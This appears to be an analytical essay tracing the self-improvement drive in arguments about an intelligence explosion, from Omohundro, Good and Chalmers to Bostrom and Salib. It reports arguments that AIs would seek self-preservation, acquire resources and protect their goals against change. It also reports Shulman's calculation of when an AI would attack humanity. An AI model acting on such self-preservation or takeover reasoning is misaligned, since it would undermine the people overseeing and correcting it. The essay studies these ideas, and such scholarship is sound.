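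Omohundro also offered people as evidence. In 2008 he put the human self-improvement industry at $8 billion a year and called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature". This is an odd example, since he said repeatedly that the theory of rational choice describes people badly and will describe AIs much better. People may buy self-help books more out of unhappiness or vanity than to maximize expected utility.

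### Two papers, a few weeks apart

Later writers often cite Omohundro's two papers together, and they overlap a good deal, but they start in different places. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) takes it as given that a system improves itself. Its question is how such a system will behave after many generations of changes, when its designers may no longer understand it. Omohundro argued that it would become more predictable. Self-improvement would push it towards the rational agent of the economics textbooks, and nearly every agent of that kind would have the same four drives:

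- Efficiency: doing more with the resources it already has.
- Self-preservation: avoiding destruction, shutdown and the loss of resources.
- Acquisition: getting more matter, energy, space and time.
- Creativity: finding new ways to increase its utility.

Self-improvement is not on the list, because it is the starting point. The closest of the four is efficiency, under which Omohundro put better algorithms, better data compression and, eventually, better physical construction. He derived from it what he called the resource balance principle. Suppose a system has to divide its memory between two programs. If another megabyte would save one program three seconds and the other only one, the system should move memory from the second program to the first, and keep doing so until a further megabyte would save each the same amount of time. In symbols, if *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on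 are the resources that go to each part of the system, the best division satisfies

∂*U*/∂*r*<sub>1</sub> = ∂*U*/∂*r*<sub>2</sub> = …

Omohundro applied the same rule to the sizes of the heart and lungs in a body and to which memories are worth storing. He expected a self-improving system to rebalance itself this way as one of its first steps.

Omohundro had presented this analysis at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007. Much of the talk was about drives that would alarm people. He told the audience that because most resources are in space, you build a chess machine and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." He quoted Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion as a reason to think carefully about the technology before it arrives. Near the beginning, he said that any system which acts rationally will want to improve itself, "so this discussion actually applies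 to all AIs." That claim extended his analysis beyond the self-improving systems that a handful of groups were trying to build.

At the Foresight weekend eight weeks later, he said instead that "goal-driven" systems would want to improve themselves, which sounds like a less demanding condition than rationality. *The Basic AI Drives*, which he put on his website at the end of that November, uses this version and makes self-improvement its first conclusion, where he had earlier assumed it. According to the abstract, the paper begins by showing that goal-seeking systems will have drives to model and improve themselves. It then argues that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, express them as a utility function and try to act rationally. The drives to protect the utility function, protect themselves and acquire resources come later.

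By 2013 Omohundro had made self-improvement a separate item in his list, alongside self-protection, resource acquisition and efficiency. He still classed a better chess algorithm as efficiency and reserved self-improvement for systems that completely redesign themselves. The distinction makes little difference to the motive, since a system has the same reason to make a complete redesign as a small one. Either change uses resources once and benefits the system for as long as it runs.

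### Whether the argument is circular

Omohundro said at the Summit that rational systems will want to improve themselves, and that self-improvement will make systems rational, whatever they were like to begin with. These two claims leave open how a system that isn't yet rational would start improving itself.

His case for the second claim relies on what he called vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. He gave the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive around the bay indefinitely, each time moving to a place they prefer, and use up petrol only to return to where they started. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and several economists and statisticians after them, had proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain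 axioms must act as if it maximizes expected utility. Omohundro doubted that an AI with a complicated history could be relied on to satisfy such axioms, so he restated the result in terms of vulnerabilities. An agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some set of beliefs, has at least one vulnerability.

Evolution removes vulnerabilities too, but only those that are doing damage at the time. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Its ancestors had not encountered shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. He argued that a self-improving system could examine itself for weaknesses that nothing had yet exposed, and remove them. In the 2013 article, he described rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" towards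 which self-improving systems move.

Together the two claims form a loop, which is not necessarily a fallacy. It can be true both that people who read a lot become good readers and that good readers read a lot. But this gives no reason to expect someone who has never opened a book to start. Similarly, the two claims could explain why a system that is already rational, or already improving itself, would become more so. They do not show that a system that is neither will become either, so they cannot support the statement that the analysis "applies to all AIs".

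Omohundro used "rational" in two senses. In the strong sense, a rational system has no vulnerabilities, and all its choices fit a single utility function. In the weak sense, it has a goal, considers the consequences of its actions and picks the action that seems most likely to achieve the goal. He meant the weak sense when he told the Summit that rational behaviour was "just common sense!" and that it was hard to see how anyone could do anything different. The chess robot needs to be rational only in the weak sense to decide on its rewrite. It could have circular preferences about which opening to play and still compare 108,900 with 100,000.

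The charge of circularity fails against the 2008 version of Omohundro's argument, which explicitly starts with goal-seeking and reaches full rationality only later. A system that is rational in the weak sense wants to improve itself, and doing so brings it closer to rationality in the strong sense. Omohundro also allowed for systems that are irrational as a whole. He argued that if some part of such a system can roughly judge the consequences of its actions, that part will try to extend its rationality to the rest, so self-modification tends only to make the system more rational.

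But even the weaker starting point assumes a lot, because a program can be very good at a task without pursuing success by any available means. A machine-learning researcher raised this objection in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a post about the idea that intelligent systems tend to become more rational as they learn. The researcher suggested that the 2008 argument assumes an AI that already has "a certain sufficient 'level of rationality'", which some AIs may never reach. The example is a program that learns to sort pictures into categories and is scored on accuracy. Even a perfect classifier would make mistakes, because some pictures are ambiguous. If the program pursued a high score as the chess robot pursues winning, it would recognize that it could score 100% by replacing the test pictures with pictures from a single category. In the researcher's experience, such programs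 don't pursue solutions like this even when they have the opportunity.

The researcher suspected that imperfectly rational systems will sometimes try to become more rational, but will not cross certain limits by themselves. The post compares this to counting. Someone who keeps adding one to a number never reaches infinity, and a system that keeps improving itself by its present way of reasoning may never reach a different way of reasoning.

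In the discussion below the post, a commenter defended the opposite view with an imaginary agent that is perfectly rational except that its builders have made it certain that 51, which is 3 times 17, is a prime number. No evidence can change its mind. But if the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to make the successor incapable of doubting this, because it expects any intelligent machine to confirm that 51 is prime. The successor does the division and corrects the error. The example shows rather well how a system could get rid of a flaw that it cannot see. But the agent was perfectly rational in every other respect, so it started well above the level at issue in the post.

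The example of the driver who goes round the bay raises a related difficulty. At each stop the driver prefers the next town, so every leg looks like an improvement. To recognise the loop as a flaw, the driver has to consider the whole circuit and care about the petrol. A system that evaluates only the next step would never notice anything to repair. Even a system that noticed the flaw might not think it worth repairing if it was unlikely ever to enter the loop. Omohundro accepted this last point. He said in 2008 that a system would have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He therefore expected self-improving systems to approach the textbook agent without necessarily becoming one.

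### Rationality by design

Omohundro later gave a simpler reason to expect rational systems, which is that engineers will build them. His example in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) was Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the rockets it shoots down are very inaccurate and often cost only a few hundred dollars. Stopping a rocket that is likely to land harmlessly in a field is not worth the expense. The control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the cost of stopping it, and choose among rockets when several arrive together. People will die if the designers get this wrong, so they have every reason to make the system's choices consistent, which means making it maximize expected utility. A system designed this way can be rational from the day it is switched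 on, without having improved itself first.

This avoids the circle altogether, but a perfectly rational agent would have little reason to improve itself. Omohundro wrote out a formula for optimal action, in which an agent considers every sequence of actions it could take and everything it might observe as a result. An agent that followed this formula would already make the best possible choice at every step, so rewriting its software could not improve its choices. It could still want better sensors or stronger arms, but only a system that falls short of the formula, and is rational enough to see that it could do better, would want better algorithms.

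All real systems are limited in this way, because the formula requires too much computation. With *S* possible observations and *A* possible actions at each of *N* steps, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of *N* × *S<sup>N</sup>* × *A<sup>N</sup>* operations. For ten observations, ten actions and ten steps, that is 10<sup>21</sup>. Real systems therefore have to approximate, and Omohundro described how the best approximation changes as a system gets more computing power. The weakest systems only react to stimuli. With more power they learn, then remember particular events, then deliberate, then reason about their own reasoning, then improve themselves, and finally become fully rational.

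Self-improvement is therefore near the top of Omohundro's own scale. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same article, that weaker systems will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can act on their motivations. A system that can only react to stimuli cannot work out that it would benefit from a better design. If it moves up the scale, someone else is probably improving it, at least until it can deliberate.

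A rational design also doesn't guarantee that a system will consider improving itself. Iron Dome's control system selects which rockets to shoot at. It could make each of those decisions perfectly and never rewrite its tracking software, because that is not one of the options it compares. The same is true of a chess program that chooses only among legal moves, however well it plays. Omohundro's chess robot is different because it can consider anything that would lead to more wins, including closing the board for ten days and working on its own code. He usually confined his claim to "sufficiently advanced" or "sufficiently powerful" systems. For his argument to hold, such a system needs more than skill at a task. Its model of the world must also include the fact that it runs on code it could change.

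## How the drive was joined to the explosion argument

By early 2008, a reader could have combined Good's argument that a clever enough machine could design a better one with Omohundro's argument that it would want to. But for several years, writers on AI risk mostly cited Omohundro to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. The most careful version of the explosion argument, published in 2010, left the machines' motives as an open question.

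### Chalmers's proof by induction

That author was David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, who thought that academics had neglected Good's idea, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which makes it roughly Good's ultraintelligent machine. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

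1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualified every premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters".

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to simulate, and that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise holds if people build AI by a method that they can then improve. Writing a program qualifies, because programmers can nearly always improve it. Bowden had recommended sexual reproduction as the way to make human brains, but Chalmers pointed out that better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies.

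The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers rebuilt it as a mathematical induction. Let AI<sub>1</sub> be the first AI+, let AI<sub>0</sub> be whoever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system AI<sub>*n*</sub> creates a successor, AI<sub>*n*+1</sub>, that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++.

Good's wording had left room for improvements that shrink until they hardly matter. Chalmers filled this gap with what he called a proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He defended it by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. Their design abilities differed fairly little, he argued, yet Turing produced a computer and the average human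 produced nothing of importance. But this compares two designers at one time, and the thesis is about whether such a gain carries over from one generation to the next.

Suppose each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence. Since 1.1<sup>49</sup> is about 107, the 49th system is the first to reach that level. People build the first system, and machines build the other 48. Chalmers considered a machine that takes two years to produce a successor both 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor then needs one year, the next machine six months, and so on, so all 48 steps would take less than four years if physical limits did not intervene. But each machine also has to use its ability to build a better successor, which Chalmers treated as a separate matter.

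### What "absent defeaters" covers

In his introduction, Chalmers wrote that a series of ever more intelligent machines should follow if every machine "does what it is capable of". He expressed the same condition in the formal argument with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers explained in a footnote that people will do something if they are able to, are sufficiently motivated and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. He therefore divided the defeaters, which stop an able person from acting, into motivational ones and situational ones, such as wars and shortages of resources. Motivation and circumstances correspond to two of the four conditions that Good's argument needs, motive and opportunity. The proportionality thesis covers the other two, capacity and sufficient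 returns.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed. In an article for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That reading would make the conclusion nearly trivial, since an explosion will occur if nothing prevents it. But Chalmers's published definition is narrower. If a 10% cleverer machine is no better at designing machines, the argument fails, and Chalmers could not attribute the failure to a defeater.

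The complaint has more force when it comes to motive. The word "defeater" suggests something that stops a process that would otherwise happen, yet Chalmers included "an absence of motivation". A machine that never considers building a successor therefore counts as defeated. In the same sense, every healthy adult will run a marathon this year, absent defeaters, because never having wanted to run one is a defeater. Chalmers openly labelled the step from having the capacity to using it as true by definition. But his induction therefore contains no reason to expect a machine to build a successor.

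The length of the series makes this more serious. Suppose each of the 48 machines independently has a 95% chance of being motivated to build the next one. The chance that the series continues unbroken is then 0.95<sup>48</sup>, or about 9%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 62%. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a machine probably resembles the one that built it. Another machine or a person might also take over if one machine declines. Even so, the argument depends on a motive that nearly every machine in the series would have.

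### The obstacle he thought most likely

Chalmers sorted everything that could prevent an explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles are failures of the proportionality thesis: human intelligence may be near the upper limit, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement may lead to a smaller one. Correlation obstacles arise if one ability grows without bringing other important abilities with it. Machines might keep getting better at programming, for example, without getting better at science or at making peace. The third group, manifestation obstacles, consists of the defeaters.

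Chalmers was inclined to think the last group the most serious, and motivational defeaters the most likely within it. Some of these involve people, who might lose interest in building AI+ or try to prevent others from building it. (When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ first.) Others involve the AI+ systems themselves, which Chalmers wrote might be "disinclined to create their successors", either because people had designed them that way or because they were intelligent enough to see that successors were not in their interests.

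Omohundro's argument applies directly to one part of this, the possibility that a system has no motive to improve. If almost any goal gives a system an instrumental reason to become more capable, few systems will lack a motive, and this should be as true of the 48th machine as of the first. But Chalmers also counted a contrary motivation as a defeater, which the drive does not remove, and both of his examples are of this kind. A machine that sees a successor as a threat to its interests may have the self-improvement drive and still decide against building one. And if designers have made a machine averse to successors, they have explicitly counteracted the drive, which Omohundro's definition allows as an exception.

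Chalmers did not make the connection himself. He did cite Omohundro's two papers, but two sections later, in a footnote about giving AI systems good values. In the section on obstacles he considered a different answer, that an explosion needs only a single AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+. He thought this might well be right if that system came first, but that otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it under control. He did not explain why a system would have such a value. The most obvious reason would be that someone gave it improvement as a final goal.

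Chalmers came even closer in another footnote, where he imagined a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose designer makes it value the destruction of the planet above all, and secondarily the creation of ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one of them succeeds. If Omohundro was right, the designer could leave out the second value, because a machine with the goal of destroying the planet that cannot yet do so already has a reason to build something more capable.

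Chalmers also proposed using a motivational defeater as a safety measure. Designers could give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study their behavior, and only then decide whether to build the next generation. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was very far from foolproof. The self-improvement drive is one reason it might fail, because the aversion would have to outweigh how much a better successor would advance the system's other goals.

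In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He repeated his definition of motivational defeaters but again did not connect it to Omohundro's drives. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition of the series requires every step to be at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size will be available. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen had come nearer to the subject of motive by suggesting that a lack of values might slow an explosion down. Chalmers answered that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, and that an AI could have one. He was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he now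 suspected that his argument might largely depend on it.

Chalmers also passed on a parody of the argument that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley had suggested to him. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspected that the weak point was proportionality, because a teacher who is 10% better may not turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The parody also shows how little a motive achieves by itself. Schools have wanted better teachers for centuries, and good teachers are often keen to train others, but no teaching explosion has happened.

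### The 2008 debate and the first uses of the drives

Researchers close to Omohundro's work had been arguing about the explosion before Chalmers wrote. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mainly argued about whether an AI would improve its own capabilities very quickly, which is what the slang term "foom" means. Hanson thought that AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had, according to a summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

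Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are each useful for improving others. The company sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself. It plans to go on improving its tools until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

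Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI mind, or a small team of them, should do any better.

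In Hanson's examples, UberTool and Engelbart are both determined to improve themselves, so motive was not in dispute. Hanson doubted that their determination would lead to much improvement. If he was right, Omohundro's argument makes little difference, because the scarcity of insights will limit even a machine with a strong drive to improve.

Yudkowsky focused mostly on how much past successes help a competitor succeed again, and on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought these factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. In one comment, he included "ambition" in a list of factors that other people tend to emphasise, and remarked that competitors who somehow don't want a superior position will probably not achieve one. He had argued in 2001 that almost any goal would lead an AI to want greater ability, so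 he may have thought that an AI would easily acquire ambition.

Two papers from 2010 used Omohundro's work for other purposes. One was by Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the debate. Omohundro had told the 2008 conference that comments from people in the room, particularly Shulman, had led to several additions to his paper on the drives. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered whether an AI with these drives would attack humanity if it might lose. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat is worth nothing, and cooperation is worth 30. The AI should attack only if its chance of winning is above 30%. If people can raise the value of cooperation to 60, the threshold rises to 60%. Shulman therefore suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. This would also weaken the motive for an explosion,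 because an AI that already has most of what it wants gains little from becoming more capable.

The other paper was a short statement of the Singularity Institute's position. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) cited Omohundro for the claims that many AIs will come to maximize some goal and that AIs might take resources people need to survive. They did not cite him when they discussed why an explosion might be sudden. There they weighed the feedback from AIs doing AI research against the likelihood that the easiest improvements come first, and added that plenty of hardware might be available by then. In their abstract, they described Good's machines as "smart enough to make themselves smarter", and in the next sentence they treated the machines as having done so.

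### From "may ensue" to "may motivate"

The drive entered the explosion argument between January 2011 and 2012, while a book chapter was being written. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had submitted an abstract for an academic volume on the singularity. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, they gave four reasons why AI might advance quickly once it reached human level: programs can run on faster hardware, people can copy them, researchers can edit and test them precisely, and an AI can improve itself. They wrote that once an AI is better at AI design than the programmers who made it, "a positive feedback loop may ensue," but they did not say what would make the AI start improving itself.

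In the next part of the abstract, Salamon and Bostrom cited both of Omohundro's papers and wrote that a system which selects actions to increase some quantity X will, all else equal, choose to build more powerful systems that also optimize for X. This would give each machine in Chalmers's series a good reason to create the next. But Salamon and Bostrom used it to support a different conclusion, that AIs which improve themselves will end up optimizing some utility function.

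Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote the finished chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Their argument for the explosion began with the advantages a machine would have over a human mind. They then argued that AIs with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, including self-improvement, and that this goal "may motivate a positive feedback loop". The chapter thus gave the AI a reason to start the loop, which the abstract had derived from the AI's ability alone. The drive was now a premise of the explosion argument, although the word "may" kept the claim tentative.

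### Bostrom's qualifications

In the same year, Bostrom (2012) gave the wider claim its now usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive". He observed that most people have an instrumental reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

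He was less consistent about how many agents the thesis covers. When he introduced it, he wrote that "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue these goals, but in the formal statement a few lines later he wrote only "many". The difference matters because the explosion argument needs every machine in a long series to have the motive.

One of Bostrom's convergent goals is cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning tends to lead to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He immediately added a number of qualifications, and the formal measure of the value of information makes them easier to follow. If *s* is the unknown state of the world and *U*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking action *a* in that state, then learning *s* before acting is worth

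E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*, *s*)].

The first term is the agent's expected payoff if it learns the state before choosing, and the second is its expected payoff if it chooses without knowing. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize worth 100. An agent that has to guess can expect 50, and an agent that knows which box to open gets 100, so the knowledge is worth 50. If finding out costs 60, the agent should guess. The value of the knowledge is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns, but it is zero if the agent would have made the same choice anyway.

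Bostrom similarly argued that some agents may have little reason to become more intelligent. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need to be clever itself. Enhancement takes time, effort and storage, so an agent may prefer less intelligence. Some agents may have a final goal that involves not knowing certain things, or may do better in negotiations if others can see that they are limited. Even irrationality may not be worth correcting, as Omohundro had conceded. An agent with inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but this hardly matters if it never bets. Bostrom's best example of a creature with no further use for intelligence is the sea squirt larva. It swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

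He expected the motive for enhancement to be very strong in a rational agent that had fairly unbounded final goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence. Enhancement might allow such an agent to shape the whole future according to its preferences.

This case matters most for an explosion, but here the motive depends on the expected returns. An agent can become the first superintelligence by improving itself only if self-improvement can take it that far, so its strongest reason to try assumes that an explosion, or something like it, is possible. An agent that correctly expects large returns does have a strong reason to pursue them, so the argument is not circular. But the motive adds least to the argument when the returns are in doubt. An agent that expects to gain 2% and then get stuck has only the ordinary reason to improve itself, which any of Bostrom's qualifications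 might outweigh.

Bostrom's thesis is also least reliable at the start of an intelligence explosion. He concentrated on superintelligent agents because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. The explosion argument requires the motive earlier, in a machine that is only slightly better than people at designing AI. Bostrom noted that people often have good reasons to forgo cognitive gains, since they can rely on other people's expertise and would rather use their time for something other than learning. The first AI+ might have similar reasons.

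In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeated the thesis and its qualifications for a much larger readership. Even in this book, the best known on the subject, the motive and the growth process are in separate chapters. He discussed the speed of an explosion three chapters before the motive, as a question of how much design effort goes into a system and how hard the system is to improve.

### Whether anyone became more confident

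The writers' own words do not support the claim that the drive turned the intelligence explosion from a possibility into the expected outcome. Good used the word "unquestionably" about the explosion in 1965 without stating any motive, and Yudkowsky made a confident forecast in 2001 without relying on his convergent subgoal. Later writers were more careful. Chalmers concluded only that people should take the hypothesis very seriously. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that an explosion "may" follow human-level AI, and Muehlhauser and Salamon used the same word about the feedback loop after supplying a motive for it.

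The drive did not necessarily make people less confident. Chalmers was writing for philosophers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon for an academic volume, where readers would have objected to the word "unquestionably". Several predicted dates had also passed or were approaching. But nobody in this history went from doubting the explosion to expecting it because of Omohundro's argument.

The drive gave believers a new explanation of why a machine would build a better one. Good would have answered with what people wanted from the machine, or had no answer. After 2012, believers could reply that the machine would have a goal and that greater ability would help achieve it. This also made the sceptics' case harder to make. Chalmers had asked opponents to say which obstacle would prevent an explosion, and proponents to show that no obstacle would. If the drive is real, opponents who point out that machines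 have no ambitions must also explain what would stop an ordinary goal from producing them.

### The combined argument

None of these writers set out every step in a single list. Put together, their argument is this:

1. People will build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. This AI has a final goal, and improving itself or building a successor is among the actions it considers.
3. Greater capability would help it to achieve almost any final goal, so it has an instrumental reason to improve.
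4. Nothing gives it a stronger reason not to, whether that is the cost, the risk, another of its goals or an aversion that its designers gave it.
5. It has the access, equipment and time to make the improvement.
6. It therefore improves itself or builds a more capable successor.
7. Premises 2 to 5 are also true of the improved system, which is enough better at design to make the next improvement at least as large, and soon.
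8. The process therefore repeats, and machines rapidly reach far more than human intelligence.

The first premise and the seventh premise's claim about design come from Good and Chalmers. The second and third premises come from Omohundro and Bostrom. The fourth and fifth restate Chalmers's "absent defeaters" as claims that someone has to defend.

The self-improvement drive is the third premise, and it shows only that the AI has one reason to improve. For the AI to act on that reason, the fourth premise must also be true. That premise is much harder to support, because a single strong reason against improving is enough to make it false. It can also depend on the seventh premise. An AI that wants to win chess games gains nothing from a brilliant successor that prefers to sort mail. If the AI cannot be sure that a successor will share its goal, the same desire to win that led it to consider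 building one also gives it a reason not to.

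## Reasons a goal-seeking system might decline to improve itself

A chess robot that rewrites itself to win more games might come out of the rewrite no longer wanting to win. In the earlier version of Omohundro's example, ten days of rewriting raised the robot's lifetime total from 100,000 wins to 108,900, a gain of 8.9%, and its goal was never at risk. Suppose instead that the rewrite has a probability *q* of destroying the goal, in which case the robot never plays again. It can then expect 108,900 × (1 − *q*) wins, so the rewrite is worthwhile only if

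*q* < 1 − 100,000/108,900 ≈ 0.082.

If the risk is above about 8.2%, the robot should leave itself alone. In general, let *T* again be the time the robot has left, *k* the time the rewrite takes and *g* the fractional gain. The condition becomes

*q* < 1 − *T*/[(*T* − *k*)(1 + *g*)].

A longer life raises the highest acceptable risk only a little. As *T* grows without limit, that risk approaches *g*/(1 + *g*), which is 9.1% for a 10% gain and 1% for a 1% gain. If improvements could not damage its goal, a robot that ran forever would have reason to make any lasting improvement, however small. When they can, some improvements are not worth making however long the robot runs, because the damage lasts as long as the benefit.

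Omohundro and Bostrom both predicted goal preservation, the tendency of a system to protect its present final goals from change. This tendency comes from the same calculation as the self-improvement drive, but here it works against that drive. It therefore weakens the combined argument's fourth premise, that nothing gives the AI a stronger reason not to improve, by an amount that depends on *q*.

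### A successor as a threat to its maker

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that *q* would usually be high. He had circulated a draft in 2023. Salib took the standard argument that humans should fear advanced AI and applied it to an AI in the humans' position.

The standard case for hesitating to build something cleverer than ourselves has three premises. The first, called the orthogonality thesis, is that a system of any ability could have any goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that most systems would protect themselves and acquire resources, at the expense of anyone in their way. The third is that alignment, which here means giving a system the goals its maker intends, is hard. None of these premises depends on the maker being human, so if they give people reason to hesitate, they give a machine the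 same reason. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion.

Chalmers had suggested in passing that a machine might see that creating successors was not in its interests. Salib worked out why by going through the ways an AI might try to keep its successor loyal, using the example of an AI that makes paperclips.

If a paperclip-making AI builds a cleverer machine to collect steel, the new machine might take apart the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the successor the maker's objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training, may not prevent this. Such a formula usually has to reward a machine for what that machine does, since a reward for every paperclip made in the world would teach it very little. A copy would therefore reward the successor for its own paperclips, and the two machines would compete for wire.

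Next, Salib supposed that the two machines share a single score, or that the first AI simply retrains itself. This removes the rivalry, but the AI may have learned a goal other than the one the score measures. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In an experiment Salib described, a program earned rewards in a virtual world for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more. The researchers then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

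An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending wire. If it retrains itself on the same reward formula, the new version might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The new version would make more paperclips, so it would be an improvement by the formula, but it would be a disaster by the standards of the AI that decided to retrain, which valued bending wire.

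Salib expected such mismatches to be common. During training, many other goals go along with the intended one, and a system can earn its first rewards by pursuing one of those. A nearby goal is also easier to plan for than a remote one. People plan their mornings around breakfast, and rarely around how many descendants they will have. The AI cannot copy its real goal into the successor, because training has spread that goal across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

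This last step limits the argument to systems that learn their goals. The designers of Omohundro's chess robot wrote down its utility function, and the robot could copy it exactly. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile before making it, so *q* is zero as long as the machine's axioms are true.

Nobody has measured *q* for current systems. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the formal results on goal preservation are conditional and concern idealized agents. It also cites experiments in which alignment-related behaviour shifted over a limited sequence of updates, and treats longer sequences as an open question. These shifts are some evidence that *q* is above zero for trained systems, but they don't establish whether it is nearer 1% or 50%.

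### Which ability arrives first

A high *q* will deter an AI from improving itself only if the AI knows that *q* is high. Salib therefore distinguished three abilities: improving oneself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. He argued that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires them.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger to people |
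|---|---|---|
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Has to solve both problems at its original level of ability, then improves safely | Low |
| Improve, see the risk, align | Starts at once, stops when it sees the risk, resumes after solving alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
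| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thought the most likely order by far was that an AI would first recognize the risk of self-improvement, then become able to improve itself, and only later solve alignment, because easier abilities should come before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs to know a great deal about machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since aligned systems are apparently rare among the possible kinds of capable AI. He found the same order among people. Nearly everyone can follow the plot of a film about dangerous robots, only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

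From this he predicted that when AIs reach roughly human ability, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way," because they will see the danger but not yet be clever enough to remove it. During the plateau, people would have a fair chance to solve alignment first. That condition matters, because if developers order the improvement anyway, AI can keep getting better without proving him wrong.

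His ranking is plausible for an AI that reasons its way to self-improvement. But a system can also improve by trying changes and keeping the ones that score well. Lenat's Eurisko did this without any awareness that it had goals or could lose them. Salib replied that such blind improvement is less reliable than deliberate research, and that the classic argument concerns rational agents. Both points are fair, but an intelligence explosion would still count as one if it began with blind improvement.

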